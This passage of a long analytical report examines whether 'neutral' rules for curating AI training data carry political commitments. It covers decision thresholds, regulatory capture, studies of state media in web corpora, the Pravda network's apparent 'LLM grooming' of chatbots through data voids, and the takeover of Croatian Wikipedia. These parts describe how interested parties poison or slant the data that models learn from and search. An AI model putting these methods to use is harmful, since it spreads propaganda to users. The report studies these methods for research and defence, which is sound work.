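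| US federal purchasing | "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" | Not named | The agency | Vendor's documents, sometimes with prompt pairs | Loss of the contract, plus decommissioning costs |
| FTC proposal | No hidden steering away from accuracy | What consumers expect | The FTC, then the courts | Company's conduct against its disclosures | A deception case |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational value | "School curricula", no country given | A classifier trained on a model's grades | Grade of at least 3 out of 5 | Page left out |
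| Tilde | No Russian state propaganda | Sanctions lists and blocklists; none for topics | The developers | Web domain and, for Russian text, topic | Page left out |
| Musk's plan for Grok | Errors deleted, gaps filled | Largely what Grok has already learned | Grok | None published | Grok rewrites the text |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Objective by default | Reliable sources, not listed | Annotators and OpenAI | OpenAI's own evaluations | None from outside |

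Hardly anyone objects to accuracy, objectivity or educational value, so people seldom argue about these criteria. They would argue about the reference record, but at least five of these rules leave some or all of it unspecified. In seven of the nine rows, the organisation that builds or uses the data is also the first to judge it.

A neutral-sounding word carries a political commitment when both sides of a dispute would accept the word, but a rule applies it in a way that decides the dispute in one side's favor without argument. This can happen in at least six ways.

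### Six ways to settle a dispute with a neutral word

The simplest way for neutral wording to carry a political commitment is to leave out which record accuracy is checked against. The law firm Baker Botts objected that GSA's March 2026 draft clause gave no standard for telling "ideological content" from a legitimate safety measure. Suppose a vendor finds that its model ranks women's CVs below identical ones from men, and corrects this. One contracting officer could treat the correction as quality control and another as DEI, and both could cite the clause. "Mainstream perception" in China's standards leaves a similar gap. Wording like this leaves the decision to whoever holds the office, so the side it favours can change after an election.

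A rule can also name one side's view as its example of error. The White House order did this with "ideological dogmas such as DEI", wording that later documents dropped, restored and dropped again. The example gives officials an obvious place to start looking for errors. The order's definition of DEI also lists acts that almost nobody defends, such as distorting facts about race or sex, alongside critical race theory and "transgenderism", which people argue about. This encourages officials who agree that distorting facts is an error to treat the others as errors too. Not every example of error takes a political side. China's annotation standard, for instance, uses a perpetual motion machine.

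Some rules treat a model's unadjusted output as the truthful baseline. The FTC's complaint that Colorado's law pushes companies into "altering the output" of their models suggests that the original output was accurate, but sometimes it is not. For example, Turkish has a single pronoun, *o*, for "he", "she" and "it". A model trained on more text about male doctors than female ones may translate *o bir doktor* as "he is a doctor". If the developer makes it offer "she" as well, the altered output is closer to the Turkish.

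In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center writes that the FTC falsely claims any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. That description may overstate the proposal, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reads as a concern about suppressing correct results. People can also make the opposite mistake by assuming that an unbiased system must give every group equal results, which means choosing a baseline before looking at the data.

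Choosing which topics to check can bias a corpus even if every check is correct. Suppose two parties have each published 1,000 pages, of which 100 are false. If a curator checks only one party's pages, the corpus keeps 900 of them and all 1,000 of the other party's, and only the checked party has a public record of falsehoods. TildeOpen's developers made a similar choice when they removed certain topics only from Russian text, though they did so openly and gave reasons. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that a model can be biased overall if it refuses political questions from only one side.

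The choice of definition can decide a dispute before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose a war drives 1.2 million people abroad and another 800,000 to other parts of their own country. The 1951 Refugee Convention covers only people outside their country, so under a rule that adopts its definition, the sentence "the war created two million refugees" is false, though many people would call it true. The legal definition is a respectable choice, but it gives a lower number, which favors the government that started the war.

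The philosopher Rudolf Carnap separated internal questions, which people can answer once they have chosen a language, from external questions about which language to choose. By extension, "How many refugees are there?" is an internal question, and "What counts as a refugee?" is an external one. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argues that external questions are questions of value, although Carnap did not call them that.

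A curator has to decide how doubtful a text must be before they remove it. Most rules do not set a numerical threshold, and the curator's choice can matter as much as the evidence.

### Two curators with the same evidence

Let p be the probability that a document is false, C_k the cost of keeping a false text, and C_r the cost of removing a true one. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Keeping the document then has an expected cost of p × C_k, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_r. Removing it is cheaper when

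p × C_k > (1 − p) × C_r

which rearranges to

p > C_r / (C_r + C_k)

Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) derives a general version for any choice between two classes. Sheng and Ling's *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive* gives this simpler form.

Suppose two curators read an unconfirmed report that soldiers killed forty villagers, and both think there is a 30% chance it is false. The first is most afraid that a model will repeat an invented massacre, and considers keeping a false report four times as bad as discarding a true one. The second is most afraid of erasing evidence of a real massacre, and considers discarding a true report three times as bad as keeping a false one.

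| Curator | C_r | C_k | Threshold | Expected cost of keeping | Expected cost of removing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.7 | Remove |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 2.1 | Keep |

Suppose two curators have the same 1,000 reports and estimate that each has a 30% chance of being false. If that estimate is right, about 700 reports are true and 300 are false. The first curator would delete them all to remove the false ones, while the second would keep them all to preserve the true ones. A rule against "unreliable" text would allow either decision.

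Elkan points out that acting on the less likely possibility can be rational, so it can make sense to delete a report that is probably true. A bank may refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost much more. Developers who never consider how bad each kind of mistake is still use a threshold, because standard classifiers implicitly set it at 0.5, which is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

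China's pass marks don't penalize companies for deleting good text. In the formula, this sets C_r and the threshold to zero, so a company should delete anything that has any chance of failing. In practice the threshold will be somewhat higher, because developers need a lot of text.

The weight given to an error can reasonably differ by subject, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong football score. Elkan also lets the weight vary, because a bank loses more on a large fraud than on a small one. But a curator who can vary the weights could use a threshold of 0.2 for one party's claims and 0.75 for the other's, while telling both parties that the rule removes unreliable text.

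The formula also needs real probabilities. *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, warns that many models rank cases correctly but give scores that do not match true frequencies. This may be why Sheng and Ling got lower costs on nine of twelve datasets when they searched the data for the best threshold instead of using the formula. Someone still had to state the costs for their search. FineWeb-Edu's grades are not probabilities that a page is false, so nobody can infer from its cut-off of 3 how bad its developers thought each kind of mistake would be.

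A curator with no idea of the probability might follow the minimax rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here, that means removing a text whenever C_k is larger than C_r, whatever the text contains. The first curator would then delete every doubtful report. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, thought minimax too cautious as a general rule but allowed that it might suit some decisions.

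### Can curators leave the values to someone else?

Rudner argued that scientists face the same problem whenever they accept or reject a hypothesis. No hypothesis is completely verified, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. They should require stronger evidence that a drug is not toxic than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk."

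Jeffrey replied that scientists should report probabilities and leave others to accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for active virus. A doctor who wants to inject a child needs more certainty than a vet who wants to inject a monkey, so no single verdict suits both. If the laboratory reports a probability, each can decide whether to use the batch.

People who publish datasets could similarly keep the massacre report, give it a score of 0.3, and let each developer choose a threshold. Developers would still have to make the value judgment, but they could see that they were making one. Jeffrey admitted that his view did not fit how people write science, since physics books print Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation beside each one. This is less of a problem for a corpus, because software can easily read a score attached to every document.

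Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument had faults, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

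In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas shows that value judgments can enter earlier, when people label the data a probability is based on. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats dosed with dioxin. Pathologists re-examined the rats' liver slides in 1980 and 1990 and reached different results. In 1990, seven experts could not agree on how to classify the slides, so they voted.

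A pathologist who calls every borderline slide healthy will miss some cancers, which may lead to weak regulation, while calling them all cancerous will raise false alarms and may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally reduce this problem, but the two higher doses had caused visible liver damage, so the pathologists could recognise those slides.

Annotators who label texts as true or false must decide how to label borderline cases. Suppose they read 100 similar reports, of which 60 are clearly true, 20 are clearly false and 20 are borderline. A classifier trained on their labels should put the probability that such a report is false at about 0.4 if they mark the borderline reports false, and about 0.2 if they mark them true. A developer who filters out reports with a probability above 0.3 would remove these reports in the first case and keep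 them in the second, without knowing that the annotators had made the decision.

Jeffrey's proposal therefore helps only if the labels can express uncertainty too. A third label for "unclear" would let the publisher give a range of 0.2 to 0.4. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about their value judgments. For a training corpus, that would also mean publishing the threshold and how serious the publisher considered each of the two kinds of error when setting it.

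### A substitution test

Anyone can check a rule for hidden political commitments by asking whether the people who wrote it would accept the same wording if their opponents applied it. In this test, the opponents would judge what is accurate, choose any reference record the rule doesn't specify, and replace any example of error in the rule with one of their own.

The people who wrote the executive order would presumably reject a version of its original wording that prohibited "ideological dogmas such as religious conservatism", especially if the definition listed support for traditional marriage next to the falsification of history. They would find the wording easier to accept without an example, but they would still have to trust a Democratic administration to decide what counts as dogma. A rule that companies must reveal secret instructions to favour a party should be acceptable to both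 sides, because supporters of either party would want to know about them.

The test can also help people rewrite a rule. Tilde would probably object if a Russian developer deleted every Latvian page about history and war, but it might accept a rule to remove pages on subjects where a government jails people for dissent, whichever government that is. That rule gives a reason instead of naming a country, so people can argue about whether the reason applies.

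Some tests of models use a similar idea, including the prompt pairs in Vought's memo and what Fisher and colleagues call uniform neutrality. Under uniform neutrality, a model should express similar sentiment about Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Fisher and colleagues note that a consistent model could still give biased answers about both. The two presidents also did different things, so fair accounts of them need not be equally warm.

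A rule can pass the substitution test without resolving anything. Ukraine and Russia could both accept ISO's accuracy ratio, since each would use its own gazetteer, and they would still disagree about Crimea. Rivals may also accept a rule because it suits both. If both main parties had supported a disastrous war, each might trust the other to enforce a ban on "unpatriotic falsehoods".

A rule can also fail this test without being wrong. Astronomers would be right not to let people who believe in a flat Earth apply a rule about scientific accuracy. The test is least useful against a government that does not expect to lose power, because its officials have little reason to care how their critics would use the same words.

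### Vague wording, plain falsehoods and partial neutrality

Defenders of these rules can fairly say that vague wording is not always partisan. Drafters use words such as "reliable" because they cannot list every case, and many cases are not political. A footnote in Vought's memo gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality. Vagueness can also favour the company over the government, and Lawfare criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

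A vague rule can do political harm even if nobody intends it to. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the FTC proposal's vagueness, together with its stated origins, creates the conditions for improper "jawboning", in which officials informally pressure companies. A company that cannot tell what a rule forbids has a reason to avoid whatever the current government dislikes.

A stronger reply is that some claims are plainly false. The two curators disagreed about the massacre report because the probability that it was false, 0.3, lay between their thresholds. If that probability rose to 0.99, both would remove the report. To keep it, a curator would have to consider losing a true text more than 99 times as bad as keeping a false one. Values therefore matter less as the evidence gets better, and they hardly matter for claims about the shape of the Earth. Treating a weak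 claim as equal to a strong one would also be an error, which Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism". However, this reply depends on an honest estimate of the probability, because an official who assigns 0.99 to a true but embarrassing report will also remove it under the formula.

Others reply that a rule can be fairly neutral without being perfectly neutral. Fisher and colleagues argue that perfect neutrality is impossible, partly because the idea favours values such as tolerance. They add that the moderate position between left and right is also a political position, and that doing nothing helps the stronger side. The argument about tolerance is weaker than it seems, since a referee who insists on the rules of football can still be neutral between the teams. Fisher and colleagues grant something similar, that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible for people who accept those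 values.

"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and describes eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a model can refuse, avoid the question, present every reasonable view, or label its own bias. A whole system can treat users and topics alike, mirror each user's views, or disclose its leanings. Across the market, people can choose between models with different leanings. Each method has a drawback. For example, refusing is safe but unhelpful, and presenting every reasonable view requires someone to decide which views are reasonable.

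The researchers' own experiment shows how hard that decision is. They put several kinds of question to four models that are now old. On questions of political opinion, they wanted the models to give several views. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers. On questions about the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they wanted a direct answer, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored badly because it gave several views 69% of the time. A government that rejects some of those rights would call the direct answer partisan. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of desired answers was subjective. GPT-4o also classified the answers, including its own, and a small human check found 75% agreement.

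Most of the eight methods apply to answers, but disclosure can also work for training data. Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label" that would describe a system's leanings and their possible sources, including the training data and the people who built and tested the model. Different countries would have separate labels. The researchers leave open who should decide what the labels include.

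Recording the threshold for removing documents on each side of a dispute would be useful. If a curator removes left-leaning documents at 0.3 and right-leaning ones at 0.5, an auditor could then see the difference and ask why. Setting both to 0.4 would make the rule more neutral, but the choice of 0.4 would still reflect a judgment about whether wrongly removing a document is worse than wrongly keeping one.

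## What capture is and where it has happened

In economics and political science, capture means that a party with a stake in a decision controls how others make it, so that the procedure serves that party instead of its stated purpose. A curator who removes a report because it has a 30% chance of being false may honestly believe that false reports do more harm than missing ones. But the decision would deserve less trust if the army accused in the report had chosen the curator. Economists and political scientists have mostly studied capture in government agencies.

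### What counts as capture

The classic account of capture is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries usually acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new major airline since 1938. Each existing airline gained a lot, while each passenger lost a little and had no reason to study aviation policy. Training data could have the same problem, since a ministry may care a great deal about how chatbots describe it, and most users will never check those descriptions.

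Carpenter and Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They say an industry has captured a regulator only if it has intentionally and repeatedly turned regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They expect anyone alleging capture to first say what policy would serve the public, in terms that critics can challenge, and then show that the actual policy moved away from it, and that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it. They think people often allege capture on much thinner evidence. They add that a partly captured agency can still be better than none, and the same may be true of a slightly slanted encyclopedia.

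In the same book, the legal scholar James Kwak describes cultural capture, which can happen without bribes or threats. Regulators may adopt bankers' views because they see bankers as people like themselves, look up to them, or know them socially. Engineers on a standards committee could similarly come to think that whatever suits large developers is reasonable. Cultural capture is hard to prove, because the engineers might have reached the same view by weighing the arguments fairly.

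Suppose developers remove text that conflicts with an official register of chemicals, and the register wrongly lists a pesticide as harmless. The register could be wrong for at least four reasons.

| Explanation | How the entry came about | What an investigator would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A clerk copied the wrong line | Other errors favour nobody in particular, and the clerk corrects this one when told |
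| Ordinary bias | The reviewers all trust short laboratory tests too much | Errors lean towards "harmless" for every manufacturer, and nobody arranged this |
| Democratic control | Parliament voted to accept the risk and to list the pesticide as approved | A public law that courts can review and a later parliament can repeal |
| Capture | The manufacturer chose the reviewers | Errors favour this manufacturer, and reviewers who objected lost their posts |

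A single wrong entry is consistent with all four, so an investigator needs many entries and some record of how people made them. In the third row, a parliament can decide how much risk to accept, but its vote does not make the pesticide harmless, so a register that changed "approved" to "harmless" would be wrong.

Governments are the hardest case because they can be both the legitimate authority and the interested party. An elected government has a much better claim to decide which pesticides farmers may use than to decide what goes into a reference record about its own conduct in a war. Whether a procedure has been captured also depends on its stated purpose. China's rules on political text are mostly not captured in this sense, because the state wrote them to keep out text it opposes and they do that. They are open state control without democratic accountability, which people can object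 to on other grounds.

### Where an interested party can get in

An interested party can help write the rule, as AI companies did with China's standards. Their participation alone is weak evidence of capture, because the committee needs someone who knows how developers build a corpus. Stronger evidence would be a draft that became weaker after one company objected, with no public reason given for the change.

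An interested party can also take over the reference record, which affects every developer who relies on it, whether or not they know about the takeover. Or it can recruit or instruct the annotators, which could require few resources because post-training uses relatively few examples. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which a small amount of ideologically slanted instruction data shifted models' positions. A developer that tells its own annotators to favour a party is using its own authority, so this is capture only if the developer has promised otherwise. There seems to be no well-documented public case of an outside party capturing annotators, though companies publish so little about annotation that one would be hard to find.

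Finally, a party can change the supply of text. It can do this without contacting developers, who may follow their own rules and still collect what it has published. Most of the evidence concerns this route.

### Chinese state media in training data

The most thorough evidence comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues' *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, six connected studies that *Nature* published in May 2026. In the first, the researchers searched for Chinese state-coordinated media in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl. They compared its Chinese documents with government-scripted news articles and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party app that carries approved news. Using overlapping runs of five words, they found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese total, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia.

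The match rate reached 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions. That figure probably matters more than the 1.64%, because a model learns to answer questions about Chinese leaders mainly from text about them. The denominator of the 1.64% includes recipes and football reports, which have little bearing on those answers.

Companies might have filtered this material out before training their commercial models. Since they don't publish their corpora, the second study tested for the material indirectly, by giving models the first half of a phrase distinctive of state media and asking them to continue. A phrase counted as memorised if turning the model's ending into the real one meant changing less than 40% of the characters (the companion page *Memorization Evidence* explains the scoring). The commercial models completed 3–10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as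 for phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the phrases were in the training data. It does not show that the models had adopted the views, since a model can recite a slogan and also criticise it.

In the third study, the researchers further pretrained Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. If the extra training had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the retrained model called China a democratic country.

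According to Waight and colleagues, scripted news had a larger effect than other state media, which had a larger effect than general Chinese web text. The effect therefore did not come simply from training on more Chinese text. It also carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

The size of the effect is less certain. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* warns that recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones. A company that mixed the same 6,400 documents into a corpus of trillions of words would probably see a much smaller change.

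The fourth and fifth studies tested commercial models by asking the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine annotators compared answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each had come from. They rated the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable to the Chinese government in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions unrelated to China, their ratings did not differ meaningfully from chance, so the model was not just generally more positive in Chinese. The pattern also held for questions that real users had asked chatbots, and for questions about Russia and North Korea.

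The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Models answered questions about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the local language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government than answers in English. Where the press was freest, the language made little difference, and in a few countries the local answers were slightly less favourable.

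### What else could explain the pattern

The 37-country result is a correlation, and Good Authority reports that the researchers do not think any one of the six studies proves their claim. People in a country with a controlled press may sincerely view its government more favourably, partly because of that press, and express those views on forums that end up in a corpus. A model might also infer from the language of a prompt that the user lives in the country, and produce an answer they are likely to approve of. The Llama experiment makes state media a plausible cause, but it cannot show how much of the difference in commercial models comes from state media rather than these other sources.

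*Nature* took almost a year and a half to review the paper, and by then companies had retired most of the models in it, so the researchers repeated the studies on newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They found the same overall pattern, with a correlation of −0.89 between a country's press freedom and how much the models' answers in its language favoured the government (−1 would be a perfect straight line). The newer models also completed more of the state media phrases.

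Some of the methods had changed too. *Memorization Evidence* allowed the newer models longer replies and told them to continue the text without comment, which may account for part of the rise. According to *Cross-National Audit*, a panel of six models judged most of the new answers, whereas the original study used GPT-4o to judge GPT models and Claude Opus to judge Claude models. The rerun also left out any question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. If a model refuses mainly when an honest answer would be critical, leaving out refusals makes it look less biased than it is.

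By Carpenter and Moss's standard, these studies do not show that China's government has captured American models. It controls its press deliberately, but the researchers found no evidence that it, or any other government, had been trying to influence models. They do expect governments to try in future. A user may not care whether the influence was intended, because the answer is the same either way and gives no sign of its source. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the researchers' warning that a model "severs information and opinion from their source".

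The nationality of the people who adapt a model is a poor guide to its answers. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared how four open models answered questions about ten contested claims from the war in Ukraine. The models shared a base but had later training for different language communities. When the questions were in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. With only four models this could be a quirk, but it is a reason to doubt that a national model will be safe from a neighbour's propaganda.

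### State media from 136 countries

In October 2026, Li, Haider and colleagues published a much broader count. They searched FineWeb and its multilingual successor for the websites of state media outlets and found 118 million articles from 136 countries. They used State Media Monitor, a database that grades each outlet's independence, to sort the outlets into "independent", such as the BBC, and "controlled", such as Russia's RT.

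In the English data, the controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. But state media as a whole fell from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19%, so the controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%.

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

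Controlled outlets' share of the web data hardly changed between those two dates, while independent broadcasters almost disappeared from it. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp shift in 2024 to publishers blocking web crawlers, which independent outlets did far more often. An earlier shift, in 2016, came from a rise in controlled pages, though. Even without capture, then, a broadcaster that blocks crawlers to protect its journalism may leave a government's version of events with less competition.

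The result also depends on which year's grades the researchers use. They applied the 2025 grades to every year, and in 2025 the database moved the US agency that runs Voice of America from independent to controlled. With the 2022 grades, the rise is from 33% to 82%. A grade of "controlled" does not mean that an outlet's reporting is false, and the category includes Al Jazeera.

Smaller languages are more exposed. State media supplies 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual data and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages, and in both languages nearly 60% of that state media comes from controlled outlets. A high share is not necessarily a problem. State media supplies 7.7% of the Norwegian Nynorsk pages, but all of it comes from independent outlets.

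For Chinese, the share is only 0.2%, about an eighth of what Waight and colleagues found. The two studies used different corpora and different methods. Li and colleagues counted pages on state outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues looked for the text wherever it appeared. Much of the state's writing therefore seems to reach corpora through other sites that reprint it. *SWARM* (2026) similarly found that a blocklist of known propaganda outlets missed most of the pages supporting Russian narratives in 2,183 search results across nine languages, because mainstream sites carried those narratives too. Developers who rely on lists of banned domains, as Tilde partly did, are likely to have the same problem.

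State media can also influence a chatbot that searches the web while answering. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared the sources AI systems cited for questions in different languages. When people asked in a country's own language, 16.7% of citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled ones, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference. A separate dataset based on English questions showed no preference for state media.

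State-controlled outlets' share of citations about matched their share of traffic, so they were not over-cited relative to their audience. For commercial outlets of similar size, the share of citations was only 0.61 times the share of traffic. Carragher's non-English results rest on 2,961 citations in 16 countries, and the paper presents its AI findings as hypotheses for later work to test. These findings also concern what a system finds, which may have nothing to do with what it learned in training.

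### The Pravda network

People have alleged that the Pravda network is a deliberate attempt to influence AI models. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the network as about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. It called this "LLM grooming".

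In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Many later articles used this figure. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) object in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions, chose obscure ones, and counted some answers as repeating a claim even though they had flagged it as disinformation.

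Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test on four chatbots, using 13 English prompts based on Kremlin-linked claims. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda site to support a falsehood. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Microsoft's Copilot, in reply to narrow questions that mainstream news had not covered. The researchers therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable sources, and see little evidence of grooming.

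Their test is stronger evidence against the 33% figure than against grooming. Filling a data void with invented stories is one way to groom a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that someone can create a void on purpose. The chatbots could also search the web, so the test cannot separate what they found that day from what they learned in training.

A larger study, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), reached a similar conclusion about how often this happens. Greene and Shapiro put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even when the questions came from Kremlin propaganda, under 10% of answers agreed with it, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When models did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites, but cited reliable news far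 more often.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a much higher figure. It used only questions built from claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream news ignores. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the claim in about 70% of their answers, counting answers that named the source and cast doubt on it. The report's percentages imply that Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%.

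One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. In one answer, Mistral stated as fact that Russia had taken the town. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. When asked eight times, Mistral gave answers ranging from full agreement with the claim to finding no evidence for it.

These results are compatible because the questions were so different. Thousands of reliable pages cover a typical question about the war, so a few hundred Pravda articles make little difference. For a question about a battle that never happened, Pravda articles may be the only sources. The network therefore looks like a real attempt that has had a small effect on most answers and a larger one on answers about a few neglected topics. It is still unknown whether the network has changed what models learn in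 training. To find out, someone could turn off web search and compare otherwise similar models trained with and without the network's pages.

### Wikipedia as a reference record

Wikipedia is an attractive target because developers use it both as training text and as a standard for other text. GPT-3's filter used it as one of its main examples of good writing. When Li and colleagues tested whether state media made models' answers about disputed territories less factual, they measured factuality as agreement with Wikipedia.

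Wikipedia's test for including a claim is verifiability, which means readers must be able to check that a reliable source has published it. An editor who adds a disputed claim has to supply that source. Until 2012 the policy summed this up as "verifiability, not truth". If every published history gives the wrong year for a bridge, an editor who remembers the opening ceremony cannot correct it from memory. Wikipedia therefore measures accuracy by agreement with a record, which is what reliable publishers have printed.

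Under the rules, a reliable source is one with a reputation for checking facts. When reliable sources disagree, another policy requires editors to describe each significant view in proportion to its support in those sources. On public discussion pages, editors argue about which sources qualify and try to reach consensus. Each language edition has its own community, which elects administrators who can delete pages, lock them against editing and block users.

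These rules make it hard to insert a falsehood quietly, because it needs a published source and anyone can see who added it. They give much less protection if one group controls both the choice of sources and the power to block people.

### How a group took over Croatian Wikipedia

From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators and their allies gave many articles on the Croatian Wikipedia a far-right nationalist slant, according to a 2021 report by an outside expert for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. The clearest examples concern the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. The Ustaše killed tens of thousands of Serbs, Jews and Roma at the Jasenovac concentration camp, but the Croatian article called it a collection and labour camp and played down the killings.

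Editors who tried to correct such articles had their changes undone and their accounts blocked. Blocked editors could not vote on who should be an administrator, so each block left the remaining voters a little more favourable to the group and helped protect it from removal.

The capture lasted even though it was publicly known. Croatian newspapers reported on the problem in 2013, and the education minister advised students not to use the site. Volunteers from other editions discussed it the same year but did not remove the group. The foundation normally leaves articles to each edition's editors, which usually protects Wikipedia from interference, but in this case it helped the group keep control.

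The group lost control after the wider community of Wikimedia volunteers banned one of the group's leading administrators from every Wikimedia project in November 2020. Others in the group then lost their powers, and the remaining editors began to repair the articles.

In *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2024), Kharazian, Starbird and Hill ask why the Serbian edition, which is similar in size and age and faced similar threats, largely avoided capture. From interviews with editors, they conclude that the Croatian edition was vulnerable because it was a valuable target, its early administrators kept decisions relatively closed, and its community relied on personal authority more than formal rules. They compare only two editions, so other differences might also explain the outcome.

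The Croatian case meets Carpenter and Moss's standard better than anything known about state media or the Pravda network. Other Wikipedia editions and historians' work provide a baseline, the Croatian articles moved away from it in one direction, and public logs show who blocked whom. The slanted articles may also have affected AI models. Google trained multilingual BERT, released in 2018, on the 104 largest Wikipedias, including the Croatian one, but no one seems to have measured what the model learned from those articles.

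### Political pressure on Wikipedia

American politicians put more pressure on Wikipedia in 2025. In April, Ed Martin, then the acting US attorney in Washington, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation, alleging that it let foreign actors spread propaganda and questioning its tax-exempt status. In August, James Comer and Nancy Mace, Republican members of the House oversight committee, opened an investigation into organised efforts to bias articles. They asked for records that would identify editors whom Wikipedia's arbitration committee had disciplined. In October, Senator Ted Cruz accused the site of left-wing bias and criticised the list in which editors rate news sources.

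Some of these concerns are reasonable. The Croatian case shows that organised groups can take over an edition, and the Atlantic Council, a think tank, found that Wikipedia articles in dozens of languages linked to Pravda sites. Legislators can fairly ask how the foundation detects such campaigns.

Requests for editors' identities are different because they could change articles without anyone ordering an edit. Most editors are unpaid and many use pseudonyms, so those who fear exposure can stop working on articles about the politicians making the requests. If enough of them did, those articles would gradually change. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also planned to "identify and target" editors it accused of antisemitism, according to documents that the Jewish newspaper *The Forward* published in January 2025.

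None of this amounts to capture so far, because the politicians do not control the articles or the list of sources. Musk instead launched Grokipedia, a rival encyclopedia that the volunteers do not control.

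## Voting, cross-group agreement and statistical tests of truth

A small group could take over the Croatian Wikipedia because a few administrators' accounts held most of the power. Mathematicians, economists and engineers have designed procedures that need no administrators and use a fixed formula to calculate an answer from many people's judgments or many websites' claims. An interested party may not be able to change the formula, but it can try to supply some of the judgments. The number it needs to sway the answer varies a lot between procedures.

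### Majority voting

The main argument for trusting a majority comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it in modern terms. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member is right with the same probability p, which is greater than 1/2, and one member's being right is independent of another's. The majority of an odd-sized group is then more likely to be right the larger the group is, and the probability approaches 1. For n voters it is

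P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n.

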